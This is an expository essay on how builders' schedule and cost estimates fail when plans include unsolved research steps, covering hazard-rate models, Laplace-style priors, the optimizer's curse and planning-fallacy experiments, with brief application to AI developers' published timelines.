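# How builders' effort estimates fail when plans contain unsolved research steps

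## Builders' estimates and what counts as an unsolved research step

An effort estimate is a prediction of the time, money or labour that a piece of work will need. It usually comes from the builder, the person or organisation that will do the work, and is often too low. The error may well change in kind as well as size when the plan includes something nobody yet knows how to do.

A company wants to sell a wristband that warns people with epilepsy an hour before a seizure. The product has ten parts. Nine are ordinary: user accounts, a database, a phone app, a radio link to the wristband, text-message alerts, a page for the patient's doctor, billing, encryption and a help desk. The tenth is a program that predicts seizures from the wristband's signals. Suppose nobody anywhere has a method for predicting seizures an hour ahead without constant false alarms. The team allows one month for each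 ordinary part and three months for the predictor, and announces that the product will launch in twelve months.

Nine of those twelve months are estimated from experience. Billing might take six weeks instead of four because the bank is slow to answer emails, but many programmers have built billing systems, and this team will finish theirs. The three-month estimate for the predictor has very little basis. An engineer may find the right signal in two weeks, or the team may search for four years. A wristband may also be unable to detect whatever precedes a seizure, in which case no amount of time is enough and the other nine parts are of little use.

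### Execution steps and research steps

The nine ordinary parts are execution steps, which use methods that already work. The predictor is a research step, meaning that nobody has a working method for it when the team makes its estimate.

Statisticians drew much the same line so that governments could count what they spend on research. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), which gives the guidelines for that counting, makes uncertainty one of the criteria for research. At the outset of research, nobody can fix the cost or time precisely or be sure of reaching the objective even partly. Billing also has an uncertain cost and finishing date, but there is no serious chance that it will never work.

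Tax offices need a more precise test because tax relief depends on the answer. Under DSIT's *CIRD81910* (2023), the British science ministry's guidelines on tax relief for research, an uncertainty counts only if a competent professional in the field could not readily find out, or work out, whether something is possible or how to do it in practice. The test is applied to the field as a whole, so a firm that has never built a billing system still faces an execution step, because it can hire someone who has. If a rival has solved a problem but kept the method secret, solving it again still counts as research. That case is a little easier to forecast than a true first, since the rival's success shows that a solution exists.

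Many unknowns are not research steps. HMRC's *How to identify qualifying R&D activities (part 4)*, the British tax authority's guidance for companies, gives the example of a construction firm that does not know the ground conditions under a planned high-rise. Surveying the ground with standard instruments does not count as research, even if the survey is long and expensive, because the firm already knows how to get the missing fact. The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025) also excludes doubt about whether anyone will buy the product.

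The HMRC example closest to the wristband is a piece of collapsible furniture. Most of the design is routine, but limits on space, cost and materials rule out the standard fitting at one point, and the company's experienced designers cannot work out a substitute. Only the work on that fitting qualifies as research. The company thought its plan was routine and discovered the research step partway through. The same happens in HMRC's oil refinery example, where a catalyst degrades unexpectedly on crude from different sources and the usual remedies fail. An estimate made at the start of such a project would leave out the research.

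The distinction is one of degree, and it can shift during the work. Parts that everyone understands may be hard to combine, which DSIT calls system uncertainty. For example, a sensor and a radio may each work separately but drain the battery too quickly when used together. Turning something that scientists have shown to be feasible into a cheap and reliable product also often brings new uncertainty. In *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development*, Marshall and Meckling (1962) separated the first jet engine from the later job of developing a jet aircraft. They called the aircraft "operational development" because its designers put already tested ideas into useful equipment. They studied this milder kind of work, which still involved a good deal of uncertainty.

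Engineers can rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels. In the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, level 1 means that the basic principle has been observed and reported. Level 4 is a component that works in a laboratory, level 6 is a pilot-scale prototype that works in a relevant environment, and level 9 is a system in operation. The seizure predictor might be at level 2, a concept on paper. The US Government Accountability Office's *TRA Guide* advises that a technology should typically reach at least level 6, and preferably 7, before anyone starts developing a product around it.

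GAO also defines a "critical technology" as one that is new, or used in a new way, and that the system needs to meet its performance requirements within the planned cost and schedule. Whether the system needs the technology matters for estimates. If the wristband could sell without the predictor, perhaps as a seizure diary, the research step would put a feature at risk but not the launch date. A readiness level records how far a technology has come but is not a forecast. A technology at level 2 may be one year from working or may never work.

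Research is even harder to separate from other development in software, because programmers repeatedly design, test and repair the same code. The OECD quotes Amazon telling the US financial regulator that any dividing line between its research costs and its other development costs "would be imprecise". That matters for accounting, but a rough line is probably enough for judging an estimate, as long as it separates out the parts that might not work at all.

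### Cost, time and performance

The wristband company could launch in twelve months without solving its research problem by shipping a band that gives five minutes' warning, or one that gives an hour's warning but ten false alarms a day. It could also keep the original specification and hire forty more researchers in the hope of meeting the date. Each option changes the warning time, the false alarm rate or the number of researchers to protect the launch date.

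Marshall and Meckling, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an adviser to the US Air Force, argued more generally that a builder can nearly always hit a target for cost, time or performance by accepting worse results on the other two. A prediction of one is therefore nearly untestable if it leaves the others unspecified. They especially criticized the phrase "technically feasible". If it means only that a device would break no law of physics, it doesn't help anyone decide whether to pay for the device. If it means that the device can be built at an interesting cost and within an interesting time, nobody can refute it until someone specifies the cost and the date.

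Cost estimates can also be wrong because an estimator usually prices the current design, and then the design changes. Marshall and Meckling describe a guidance system that was supposed to weigh a few hundred pounds and ended up weighing a ton, and a development programme planned around fifteen test articles that needed forty-five. The estimator can then truthfully say that the original figure was for a different machine. Marshall and Meckling nevertheless concluded that it was fair to judge the estimate by how officials use it. An official deciding whether to fund a missile wants to know what a certain range and payload will cost by a certain date, and treats the estimate as the answer, generally with the estimators' active support.

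Whether a project falls short on schedule, budget or performance depends on the penalties. In the weapons programmes studied, contractors were penalised more for missing a performance requirement than for being late or over budget, so they mostly let the schedule and budget slip. A company that has publicly announced a launch date has the opposite incentive and will presumably sacrifice performance first. A date means little until the builder has also fixed what will exist on that date and at what cost.

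### Measuring how wrong an estimate was

The overrun factor is the actual cost or time divided by the estimate. If the wristband takes thirty months instead of the estimated twelve, the factor is 2.5, or an overrun of 150 per cent.

The factor depends on which estimate we divide by. Suppose the team sees trouble in month ten and revises its estimate to twenty-four months. The factor is only 1.25 when measured against that revision. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018), in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, use the budget at the time decision makers approved the project, because they want to know whether those people were well informed. Their critics, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, prefer the later budget in the signed contract and argue that the earlier baseline can inflate overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept the contract figure for judging contractors, but not for judging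 decisions. The early figure is surely the right one for an outsider who has to act on an announced date, since that is the figure the outsider acted on.

Bias is the average error in one direction, and spread is how much the errors still vary between projects after correcting for bias. A builder whose last three projects had factors of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 has a large bias and hardly any spread, so anyone can correct the next estimate by doubling it. Another builder's factors of 0.5, 1.0 and 4.5 also average 2, but doubling this builder's next estimate would help little. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average.

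Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. If a team is 90 per cent sure of meeting each of a hundred deadlines, it should meet about ninety of them. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) reviewed studies in which people gave ranges that they were 98 per cent sure contained an unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range about 2 per cent of the time, but it typically did so more than 25 per cent of the time. People seemed to do worse when they knew less about the subject. Their ranges missed the air distance between London and Tel Aviv 15 per cent of the time. For New Delhi to Peking, a similar distance that they knew less about, they gave wider ranges but still missed 28 per cent of the time. Weather forecasters did well at predicting the next day's temperature, which Kahneman and Tversky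 attributed to repetition and prompt feedback. A team working on a problem that nobody has solved before gets very little of either.

### The inside view and the outside view

The wristband team listed the parts of the project, estimated how long each would take and added up the estimates. This is the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the plan. Taking the outside view means setting most of those details aside and starting from how similar projects turned out. If the company's last five products all took about twice as long as planned, the outside-view forecast for this twelve-month plan is about twenty-four months.

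Kahneman and Tversky called these the internal and external approaches. They blamed the internal approach for the planning fallacy, their name for the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even after many past projects have run late. In their example, a building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather causes no delays. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial, which people do not grasp intuitively. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) later traced overly optimistic forecasts to the inside view and to a strong tendency to treat each problem as unique.

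An outside view needs a reference class, the set of past projects that the forecaster treats as similar. The last twenty billing systems of about the same size would serve for billing, but the predictor has no obvious class. Kahneman and Tversky conceded that some problems are essentially unique and have little or no relevant record, such as predicting when someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. As a partial solution for new products, they suggested comparing percentage overruns. Development projects in different technologies may be too different to compare in dollars, but their percentage overruns may still be comparable because the same factors make planning realistic or unrealistic in many kinds of work. Medical devices that each depended on an unproven algorithm might therefore serve as a class for the wristband, though two careful forecasters could easily disagree about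 whether they are similar enough.

A reference class can also be distorted by survivorship, the omission of projects that failed. Suppose that ten companies tried to build comparable devices, that six succeeded after three years on average, and that four gave up. Someone who looks only at the devices on sale will conclude that such work takes three years, and will miss the four companies that never finished. This should matter more for research steps than for execution steps, because research steps are much more likely to fail outright. Even among finished projects, missing data can make the record look better than it was, since, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out, managers with especially bad overruns may prefer not to release their figures.

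### Why anyone asks the builder

Despite these problems, builders are still worth asking because they know the plan best. Only the wristband team knows that its sensor supplier is unreliable, or that last week's experiment looked promising. Kahneman and Tversky criticized expert intuition, but they held that knowledgeable people's predictions contain much useful information and err in predictable directions. They therefore favored correcting these predictions over discarding them.

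Flyvbjerg (2022), writing about large infrastructure projects, calls the two main sources of error optimism bias, which is sincere, and strategic misrepresentation, which is meant to persuade. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it, which is hard to explain as an attempt to win approval. Marshall and Meckling observed that contractors wanted the military to accept their proposals and the military wanted the support of Congress, while contracts that reimbursed all costs carried very little penalty for a low estimate. A traffic forecaster quoted in ENR, a construction trade magazine, described pressure passing from the minister to the advisers to the consultants, until the forecasts "get 'talked up'". It is hard for outsiders to tell which source is at work, because both produce low estimates, but the remedies differ. A record of past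 overruns may help a builder who is sincerely optimistic, but one who underestimates deliberately already knows the record and needs a reason to be candid.

AI developers are builders in this sense. They publish dates for systems with abilities no current system has, and for safety results, such as a dependable way to make a very capable system act as its developers intend. Many of these dates depend on problems that nobody has solved. The developers have seen experiments that outsiders have not, but they also have investors and governments to persuade. Legislators, safety researchers and other outsiders who must plan around these dates have to decide how much to believe them.

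The evidence includes probability models of plans with an uncertain step, experiments in which people predicted when they would finish their own work, and records of completed projects, some from studies that rated how new the technology was. It also includes old predictions about when scientists would solve particular open problems, and AI developers' own forecasts with dates, some now old enough to check.

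## Why one unsolved step changes the probabilities of a whole plan

The wristband team reached twelve months by adding up ten estimates. Whether that is a sensible forecast depends on how much longer or shorter each part could take than estimated. The sum of the estimates for the nine ordinary parts is too low by a fairly predictable amount.

### Adding up the ordinary parts

An ordinary task can run late by much more than it can finish early. Suppose each of the nine parts takes between three weeks and two months, and most likely one month. If the probability rises in a straight line to the most likely time and falls in a straight line after it, each part takes 1.25 months on average, which is the mean of those three figures. The nine parts then take 11.25 months on average. The chance of finishing them all in nine months is below 1 per cent, even though one month is the most likely time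 for each part.

GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* estimates the cost of 32 unmanned aircraft, with seven cost elements for each. The most likely costs add up to $2.47 billion. A computer draws a random cost for each element from its range, adds up the draws, and repeats this thousands of times. Only about 15 per cent of the totals come to $2.47 billion or less. A budget of $2.61 billion would have an even chance of being enough, and one of $2.79 billion would have an 80 per cent chance. Software accounts for almost nine-tenths of the gap between the most likely total and the average total. It most likely costs $35.5 million per aircraft, but it could cost $52.5 million and cannot cost less than $32.3 million. Real ranges should probably be wider, since GAO notes that expert opinion covers only 60 to 85 per cent of the possible outcomes.

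One benefit of adding up many parts is that independent errors partly cancel. In the wristband example, each ordinary part has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 0.27 months, or 22 per cent of its average. Because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of parts, it is 0.8 months for nine independent parts, or 7 per cent of their total. The bias does not cancel, because every part overruns on average. A plan made only of such parts would overrun by about 25 per cent nearly every time, which is easy to correct. The errors cancel less if one understaffed team builds all nine parts, because the parts then tend to run late together.

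Builders may also give the median as their estimate, meaning the time they have an even chance of beating. Adding medians typically underestimates the total too when tasks can run late by more than they can finish early. Slides from Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, describe this as nearly always the case. In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, Bernhardsson (2019) modelled seven software tasks that each had an even chance of finishing within a week. Six were moderately uncertain. The seventh had about a one-in-three chance of taking either more than seven times its estimate or less than a seventh of it. The total averaged 15.7 weeks, of which the seventh task accounted for 7.4. In the worst 1 per cent of cases the total passed 112 weeks, nearly all of it spent on that task. Bernhardsson concluded that a planner should look for the most uncertain task, which need not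 be the biggest.

### A research step with a known rate

The simplest model of a research step uses a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a problem still unsolved gets solved. Suppose the predictor's rate is a constant 30 per cent a year. The chance that it remains unsolved after t years is then e^(−0.3t). The chance of success in the first year is 26 per cent, slightly under 30 because the rate applies only while the problem is unsolved. The median wait is 2.3 years, the average is 3.3, and there is a one-in-ten chance of waiting more than 7.7 years. The chance of solving it within the three months the team allowed is 7 per cent.

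If the team builds the ordinary parts first and then starts on the predictor, the whole plan will take about 51 months on average, compared with the announced twelve. The research step has a standard deviation of 40 months and everything else has one of 0.8 months, so estimating billing and the help desk more carefully would barely improve the forecast. Starting the research on the first day would help much more, but the predictor would still have only a 26 per cent chance of being ready within the year.

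In this model, failure doesn't change the expected wait. After five years without success, the median remaining wait is still 2.3 years, the same as on the first day. That would be right if the odds were known, as in a lottery, but nobody knows the odds of solving seizure prediction.

### A research step with an unknown rate

Suppose the team thinks the predictor is equally likely to be an easy problem, with a hazard rate of 100 per cent a year, or a hard one, with a rate of 5 per cent. After three years of work, an easy problem would have a 5 per cent chance of remaining unsolved, and a hard one would have an 86 per cent chance. A team that has failed for three years should therefore be about 95 per cent sure that it has the hard problem. It should lengthen its forecast because it has learned that the problem was probably hard from the start.

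In practice the rate could take any value. A convenient assumption is that it averages one in three per year and that low rates are more likely than high ones (formally, an exponential distribution). Averaging e^(−rate × t) over all possible rates gives a chance of 3/(3 + t) that the problem is still unsolved after t years. The median wait is 3 years, because 3/(3 + 3) is one half. The table compares this with the constant rate of 30 per cent.

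| Years of work | Still unsolved, known rate | Still unsolved, unknown rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 75% |
| 3 | 41% | 50% |
| 5 | 22% | 38% |
| 10 | 5% | 23% |
| 30 | 0.01% | 9% |

The two models' predictions differ enormously after a decade but are nearly the same in the first year, so a forecaster cannot use early results to choose between them.

After five years without success, the chance of waiting at least s more years is 8/(8 + s), so the median remaining wait is 8 years. Over those five years, the hazard rate has dropped from 33 to 12.5 per cent a year. *A Compounded Probability Model for Decreasing Hazard and its Inferential Properties* (2020) credits Proschan with first showing, in 1963, that a mixture of constant rates produces a falling one. The general rule, which *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) states for human mortality,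 is to multiply the weight on each possible rate by the chance that something with that rate would have lasted this long.

The average wait under 3/(3 + t) is infinite, even though somebody is certain to solve the problem eventually in this model. This is because the model allows rates very close to zero, and the enormous waits they produce dominate the average. The average falls to about 9 years if we rule out rates below 1 per cent a year, and to about 16 if we rule out only those below 0.1 per cent. Nobody has evidence that could settle which cut-off is right, but the median stays close to 3 years either way. For a research step, it is therefore safer to quote a median, or the chance of success by some date, than an average. In Bernhardsson's software model, a task's average duration also becomes infinite when its uncertainty is itself unknown.

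In a milder version, the expected time remaining is finite but grows as the project goes on. In Cook's *The longer it has taken, the longer it will take*, completion times follow a power law, a distribution in which very long projects are fairly common. With one plausible setting, a project starts with one year of expected work ahead, and if it is unfinished a year later, it has two. Cook adds that this holds only for someone who knows nothing except the time elapsed. If the team has finished some of the pieces, a forecaster should use that information.

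In economists' models of research races, news of partial success can also shorten the forecast. In Choi's *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (1991), a firm that sees a rival pass an intermediate stage has fallen behind but also learned that the problem may be easier than it feared. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (1997), firms without such news grow pessimistic, cut their spending and may leave the race. That makes a long run of failure worse than the formula implies, since the formula assumes that somebody keeps trying equally hard.

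Some problems have no solution of the kind the team wants. In Klein, Marlats and Menager's (2026) model of research funding, success may be impossible, and belief that it is possible falls as time passes without a result. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that no wristband signal precedes a seizure by an hour, and that if one does, the hazard rate for finding it is 30 per cent a year. After five years of failure, the chance that the task is impossible has risen to 53 per cent. The remaining wait no longer has a median, because the team is now more likely than not never to succeed.

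### Starting odds for something that has never happened

All of this needs a starting rate, but an unsolved problem has no successes to count. Dividing zero successes by the number of attempts gives a chance of zero, which is absurd after only a few attempts. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next attempt works is then 1/(n + 2), the same as if we had added one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After five failed years, Laplace's rule gives the predictor a one-in-seven chance of being solved in the sixth.

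The rule does badly on ambitious projects. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applies it to artificial general intelligence, meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Given 64 years of failure since the field began in 1956, the rule puts the chance of success by 2036 at 20 per cent. But it also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten years. The 91 per cent figure depends on treating each year as one attempt. For the same research, two-year attempts would give 83 per cent and one-month attempts 99 per cent.

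*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) shows the same fault with earthquakes. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, a seismologist who treats the decade as one trial gives a two-thirds chance of another quiet decade, while one who counts ten yearly trials gives 11/21, or 52 per cent. The paper fixes this by treating time as continuous. After a time T without the event, the chance of a further time t without it is T/(T + t), whatever the unit of time.

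With T equal to 3, this is the 3/(3 + t) formula. The unknown-rate model therefore matches the beliefs of someone who has watched three years of failure and knows nothing else, and for them the median remaining wait always equals the time already spent. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule still includes an imaginary success. It is too optimistic about problems that anyone would expect to take a long time, especially when the record of failure is short.

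Davidson's remedy was to choose the starting odds deliberately. A "semi-informative prior" has four inputs: the chance of success on the first trial, a number of imaginary successes that controls how fast failures lower that chance, a start date, and a definition of a trial. If the first-trial chance is 1/N and there are v imaginary successes, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). Suppose the chance of solving a problem starts at 1 in 100 a year. After a hundred failed years, it is 1 in 200 with one imaginary success, 1 in 110 with ten, and 1 in 1,100 with a tenth of one. Using more imaginary successes means placing more confidence in the original odds. Davidson preferred to use between a half and one.

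The unit of trial matters much less in this scheme. A forecaster can start with a judgement such as "a 10 per cent chance in the first twenty years" and work out the monthly or yearly odds from it, so switching from years to months changes almost nothing.

The start date is harder to defend. People have arguably wanted to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting from then would add thousands of failed years to the record. With first-year odds of 1 in 50, starting the count in 2000 gave a 19 per cent chance by 2036, starting in 1956 gave 12 per cent, and starting in 5000 BC gave 0.23 per cent. Davidson argued that an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one because technology advanced so slowly then. If each year is weighted by technological progress, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 amounts to about 139 modern years. With first-year odds of 1 in 300, the ancient start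 then lowers the result only from 4.2 to 3.1 per cent.

That leaves the first-trial chance as the most important input. Davidson favoured 1 in 300, based on comparisons with other ambitious technologies and with mathematical conjectures, but called these arguments fairly weak. A reader commenting on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, the research group Epoch AI's explanation of the report, objected that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability, which made the method "useless". This seems too harsh, since a forecaster who refuses to choose a starting rate still has to act as if one existed. But the reader is right that the data contribute very little in the early years. When the starting odds are low, decades of failure barely change them, so the forecast mostly reflects the forecaster's prior opinion.

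Laplace's assumption also gives "never" zero probability, because a rate of exactly zero is a single point among infinitely many. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a version that gives it some probability, as Wagenmakers and colleagues (2023) recount in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*. Davidson's central estimate similarly gave a 10 per cent probability to the goal being unreachable.

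The method also deliberately leaves out evidence about how close the researchers are to a solution. A builder may have evidence of this kind that an outsider may lack, so these priors are better as a starting point than as a final forecast.

### Several research steps

Suppose the wristband needs three breakthroughs, in the predictor, the battery and the sensor, and each has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by the deadline. If they are independent, the chance of getting all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent, so the team should expect to miss the deadline even if it is fairly confident about each part. Now suppose the team needs only the predictor and has three independent routes to it, each with a 60 per cent chance of working. The chance that all three fail is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent, which leaves a 94 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

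Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, which is doubtful if the same people do all the work or if every attempt relies on the same theory. Suppose there is an even chance that the underlying science is ready. If it is, each attempt has a 90 per cent chance of success, and if not, 30 per cent. Each attempt still has a 60 per cent chance overall, but the probabilities of the combined outcomes change.

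| | Independent | Shared cause | Succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three must work | 22% | 38% | 60% |
| One of three is enough | 94% | 83% | 60% |

When steps tend to succeed or fail together, a plan that needs all of them is more likely to work, while a plan that relies on backups is less likely to. Multiplying the probabilities of many necessary steps, a common way of dismissing ambitious plans, is correct only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. In the shared-cause example, one success raises the chance of the second to 75 per cent, and two successes raise the chance of the third to 84 per cent. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.75 by 0.84 gives the 38 per cent in the table. Davidson assumed independence when modelling a goal with several parts, but called the assumption fairly unrealistic because it rules out learning from two quick successes that the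 third part may be easy too.

Backups are therefore less valuable than they look. Going from one route to three raises the chance of success by 34 percentage points if the routes are independent, but by only 23 if they share a cause of failure. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, advised the US Air Force that parallel routes made most sense when the technical advance was large, when it was unclear which alternative was best, and when prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. The routes should presumably also fail for different reasons, since three algorithms that all read the same uninformative wristband signal are little better than one.

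The order of the work also affects timing. If each step has a constant success rate of 30 per cent a year, three research steps done one after another take ten years on average, and the chance of finishing them all in the first year is 0.4 per cent. Three independent routes pursued at the same time, each with that same rate, produce a first success after 1.1 years on average. In Davidson's simulations of sequential steps, the chance of finishing in any given year starts very low, climbs to a peak, and then slowly declines. Early failure is therefore weak evidence against a long chain of steps, because the chain was unlikely to be complete by then.

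### Why the announced plan tends to be an optimistic one

The calculations so far assume an ordinary plan, but the plans that outsiders hear about are the ones that somebody chose to fund or quote, and that choice creates a bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each value with an error that is right on average and has a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it will be disappointed by that much on average. With thirty options the average disappointment is about 2, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains. This happens even when nobody lies or is optimistic, because picking the highest estimate favors options with lucky errors.

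*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves this by comparing the chosen option with the option that is truly best. The chosen option has the higher estimate and the lower true value (or they are the same option), so its true value must fall short of its estimate by at least as much as the best option's does. The best option's shortfall averages zero because its estimate is unbiased. The chosen option's average shortfall is therefore at least zero, and more than zero whenever the wrong option might be chosen.

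The most attractive schedule estimate is the shortest. Suppose three teams offer to build the predictor, any of them would need 36 months on average, and their honest estimates have a standard deviation of 12 months. The shortest estimate will average about 26 months. If thirty teams offer, it will average about 12 months. For the billing system, where the standard deviation might be one week, the shortest of three estimates will be about six days too short on average. The error from choosing the shortest estimate grows in proportion to the spread of the estimates, so it is largest for research steps.

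It also favours speculative plans over well-understood ones. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave the example of ten boxes of gold coins. One has a reliable label that reads 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels are unreliable, and the highest reads 60. Someone who goes by the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets fewer coins than the reliably labelled box holds. A funder who compares a routine two-year plan with nine speculative plans may make the same mistake.

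The effect shrinks when the options differ a lot, because the one with the highest estimate is then usually the best. But it shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler reported before they corrected an error in their simulation in 2007. When the true values of the three options are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper, even though the analyst picks the right option 73 per cent of the time.

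Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate towards what similar options have usually been worth before choosing, and adjusting the less reliable ones more. This is only as good as the forecaster's estimate of what is usual. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also describes choosing with one set of estimates and then forecasting with a second, independent set, which doesn't require knowing what is usual. An outsider could do this by asking people who had no part in the original bid how long the winning plan will take.

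### What project records should show if the models are right

If the models are roughly right, plans with a research step should overrun by more on average than plans without one. Their median overrun need not be larger, because a builder who quotes the median of 3/(3 + t) will be on time half the time, however large the average overrun. In the data set of software tasks that Bernhardsson examined, the median task took exactly as long as estimated, while the mean overrun factor was 1.81. If the typical research project is also late, there must be another cause, such as optimism, the habit of adding up most likely times, or the selection of short estimates.

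The models differ more sharply on spread. One measure of spread is the time by which nine in ten similar projects have finished, divided by the time by which half have. That ratio is 1.1 for the nine ordinary wristband parts, 3.3 for a research step with a known constant success rate, and 9 for one with an unknown rate. The unknown-rate model also implies that the yearly success rate among problems still unsolved falls as they age. A steady rate would support the constant-rate model, while a rising one would count against both models and suggest that research accumulates towards a solution or that tools are improving.

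The models also predict that some projects will fail outright. A team with three years of money and a constant success rate of 30 per cent a year runs out of money before succeeding 41 per cent of the time, and with the unknown rate this rises to half the time. These projects have no overrun factor because they have no finishing date, and survivorship bias often keeps them out of the record. If a record that included them showed that plans with research steps failed no more often than other plans and overran by similar amounts, the models would be wrong about builders. Builders would then either know far more about their unsolved problems than the models assume, or start only when the problem is nearly solved.

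## Experiments on how people predict the time their own work will take

Adding up task estimates can produce a plan that runs late even when each estimate is honest and sensible. Builders may also be too optimistic about each task. Psychologists have looked for this optimism by asking people when they will finish something and then checking when they did.

When Kahneman and Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1977, they had little evidence for it. They pointed to scientists and writers, who notoriously underestimate how long their projects will take despite years of missed schedules, and to one earlier study of engineers' predictions for power station repairs. They thought that adding a margin for delays is rarely enough, because people stay too close to their original figure. They also suspected that people who know a project in detail, or are deeply involved in it, see the record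 of similar projects as less relevant, which would make builders especially prone to the error.

### Students' thesis dates and assignments

For *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at a Canadian university who were close to finishing an honours thesis. Each student predicted, as accurately as possible, when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished had predicted 34 days on average and took 55.5. The other four had still not finished two semesters later, so the 55.5-day average leaves out the slowest students.

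The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These worst-case predictions averaged 48.6 days, and only 49 per cent of the students finished by their own worst-case date.

Many students finished within five or ten days of their prediction and some finished very late, but hardly anyone finished much earlier than predicted. Students who predicted later dates still tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

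Further studies by Buehler and colleagues covered more ordinary work. The overrun factors below are based on averages.

| Work | Predicted days | Actual days | Overrun factor | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 1.6 | 30% |
| School assignments | 5.8 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 37% |
| Personal tasks, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 43% |
| School projects, with students thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 1.2 | 44% |
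| Short computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 29% |

Students were on average 74 per cent sure of finishing school assignments by the dates they predicted, but they met only 37 per cent of those dates. Those who thought aloud were 84 per cent sure and met 44 per cent. Students who had been warned that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to look good probably didn't cause the optimism.

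The recordings of students thinking aloud fit Kahneman and Tversky's account of the inside view. About 71 per cent of the students' thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3 per cent were about problems that might come up, and 1 per cent were about problems with earlier projects.

These studies measured when people finished, not how much effort the work took. The computer tutorial took about an hour, but students needed almost a week to get it done. They could have known exactly how long the tutorial was and still misjudged when they would get round to it. A software team that works on billing all day has less opportunity to make that mistake.

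### Removing the bias without improving accuracy

Buehler and colleagues used the tutorial to test whether thinking about the past would make predictions more accurate. Some students first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished similar assignments. This made almost no difference. They predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. Others also worked out what date their usual habits implied and described a plausible way they might end up finishing on that date. These students predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60 per cent of them finished by the predicted time.

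The students who had received help no longer showed an average bias, and their predictions were too long about as often as they were too short. But their predictions were no more accurate, missing by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for students who had received no such help.

Outside observers, by contrast, overestimated how long the students would take. Another 123 students each predicted when one of the unaided students would finish the tutorial, after seeing that student's own prediction and deadline, along with the student's plans, past record, or both. On average, the observers predicted 8.5 days, while the students had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. The observers missed by 2.7 days on average, more than the students did, though the difference could be due to chance.

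Observers thought about possible obstacles far more often than the students did, and their predictions were too pessimistic even when they had seen only the students' plans. Being generally suspicious of builders is therefore not enough to forecast well, because an outsider can correct the average bias without knowing which projects will be late.

According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces their tendency to underestimate how long their work will take, while paying them to finish quickly increases it. Most builders are presumably under more pressure to finish quickly than to predict accurately.

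### Software professionals and the client's wishes

Magne Jørgensen, a researcher at Simula, describes an experiment in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (2008) in which software professionals estimated the effort needed to build the same system. Some heard that the customer thought 1,000 hours was reasonable, and others heard 50 hours. Both groups also heard that the customer knew very little about the work and that they should ignore the customer's figure.

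The group that heard 1,000 hours gave an average estimate of 555 hours, the group that heard 50 gave 99, and a group that heard no figure gave 456. Most of the professionals said that the customer's number had not affected them. This pull towards a number just heard is called anchoring, and even absurd numbers can cause it. For one task, professionals gave a median estimate of 160 hours without an anchor, but 60 hours when they heard that the customer expected it to take four (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018, *Time Predictions*).

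People at a seminar estimate quickly, alone, and with nothing at stake, so Jørgensen repeated the test in the field. He paid 46 software companies from twelve countries an average of about $1,500 each to estimate the same five projects. The companies didn't know they were in an experiment, but they knew they would not get the development work, so they had no reason to bid low. Some companies, chosen at random, received specifications with small changes.

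| Change to the specification | Median estimate with the change | Median estimate without it |
|---|---|---|
| A preliminary budget worth about 100 hours, which the client admits is a guess | 724 hours | 956 hours |
| The client expects to launch within three weeks | 142 hours | 214 hours |
| The same text on 3 pages instead of 12 | 295 hours | 330 hours |

The budget lowered the median estimate by about a quarter, a large effect, though smaller than in the seminar experiments. The deadline lowered it by a third, even though a rushed project should, if anything, take more hours, because it usually needs more people, who then spend more time coordinating. The page count had little effect, and perhaps none.

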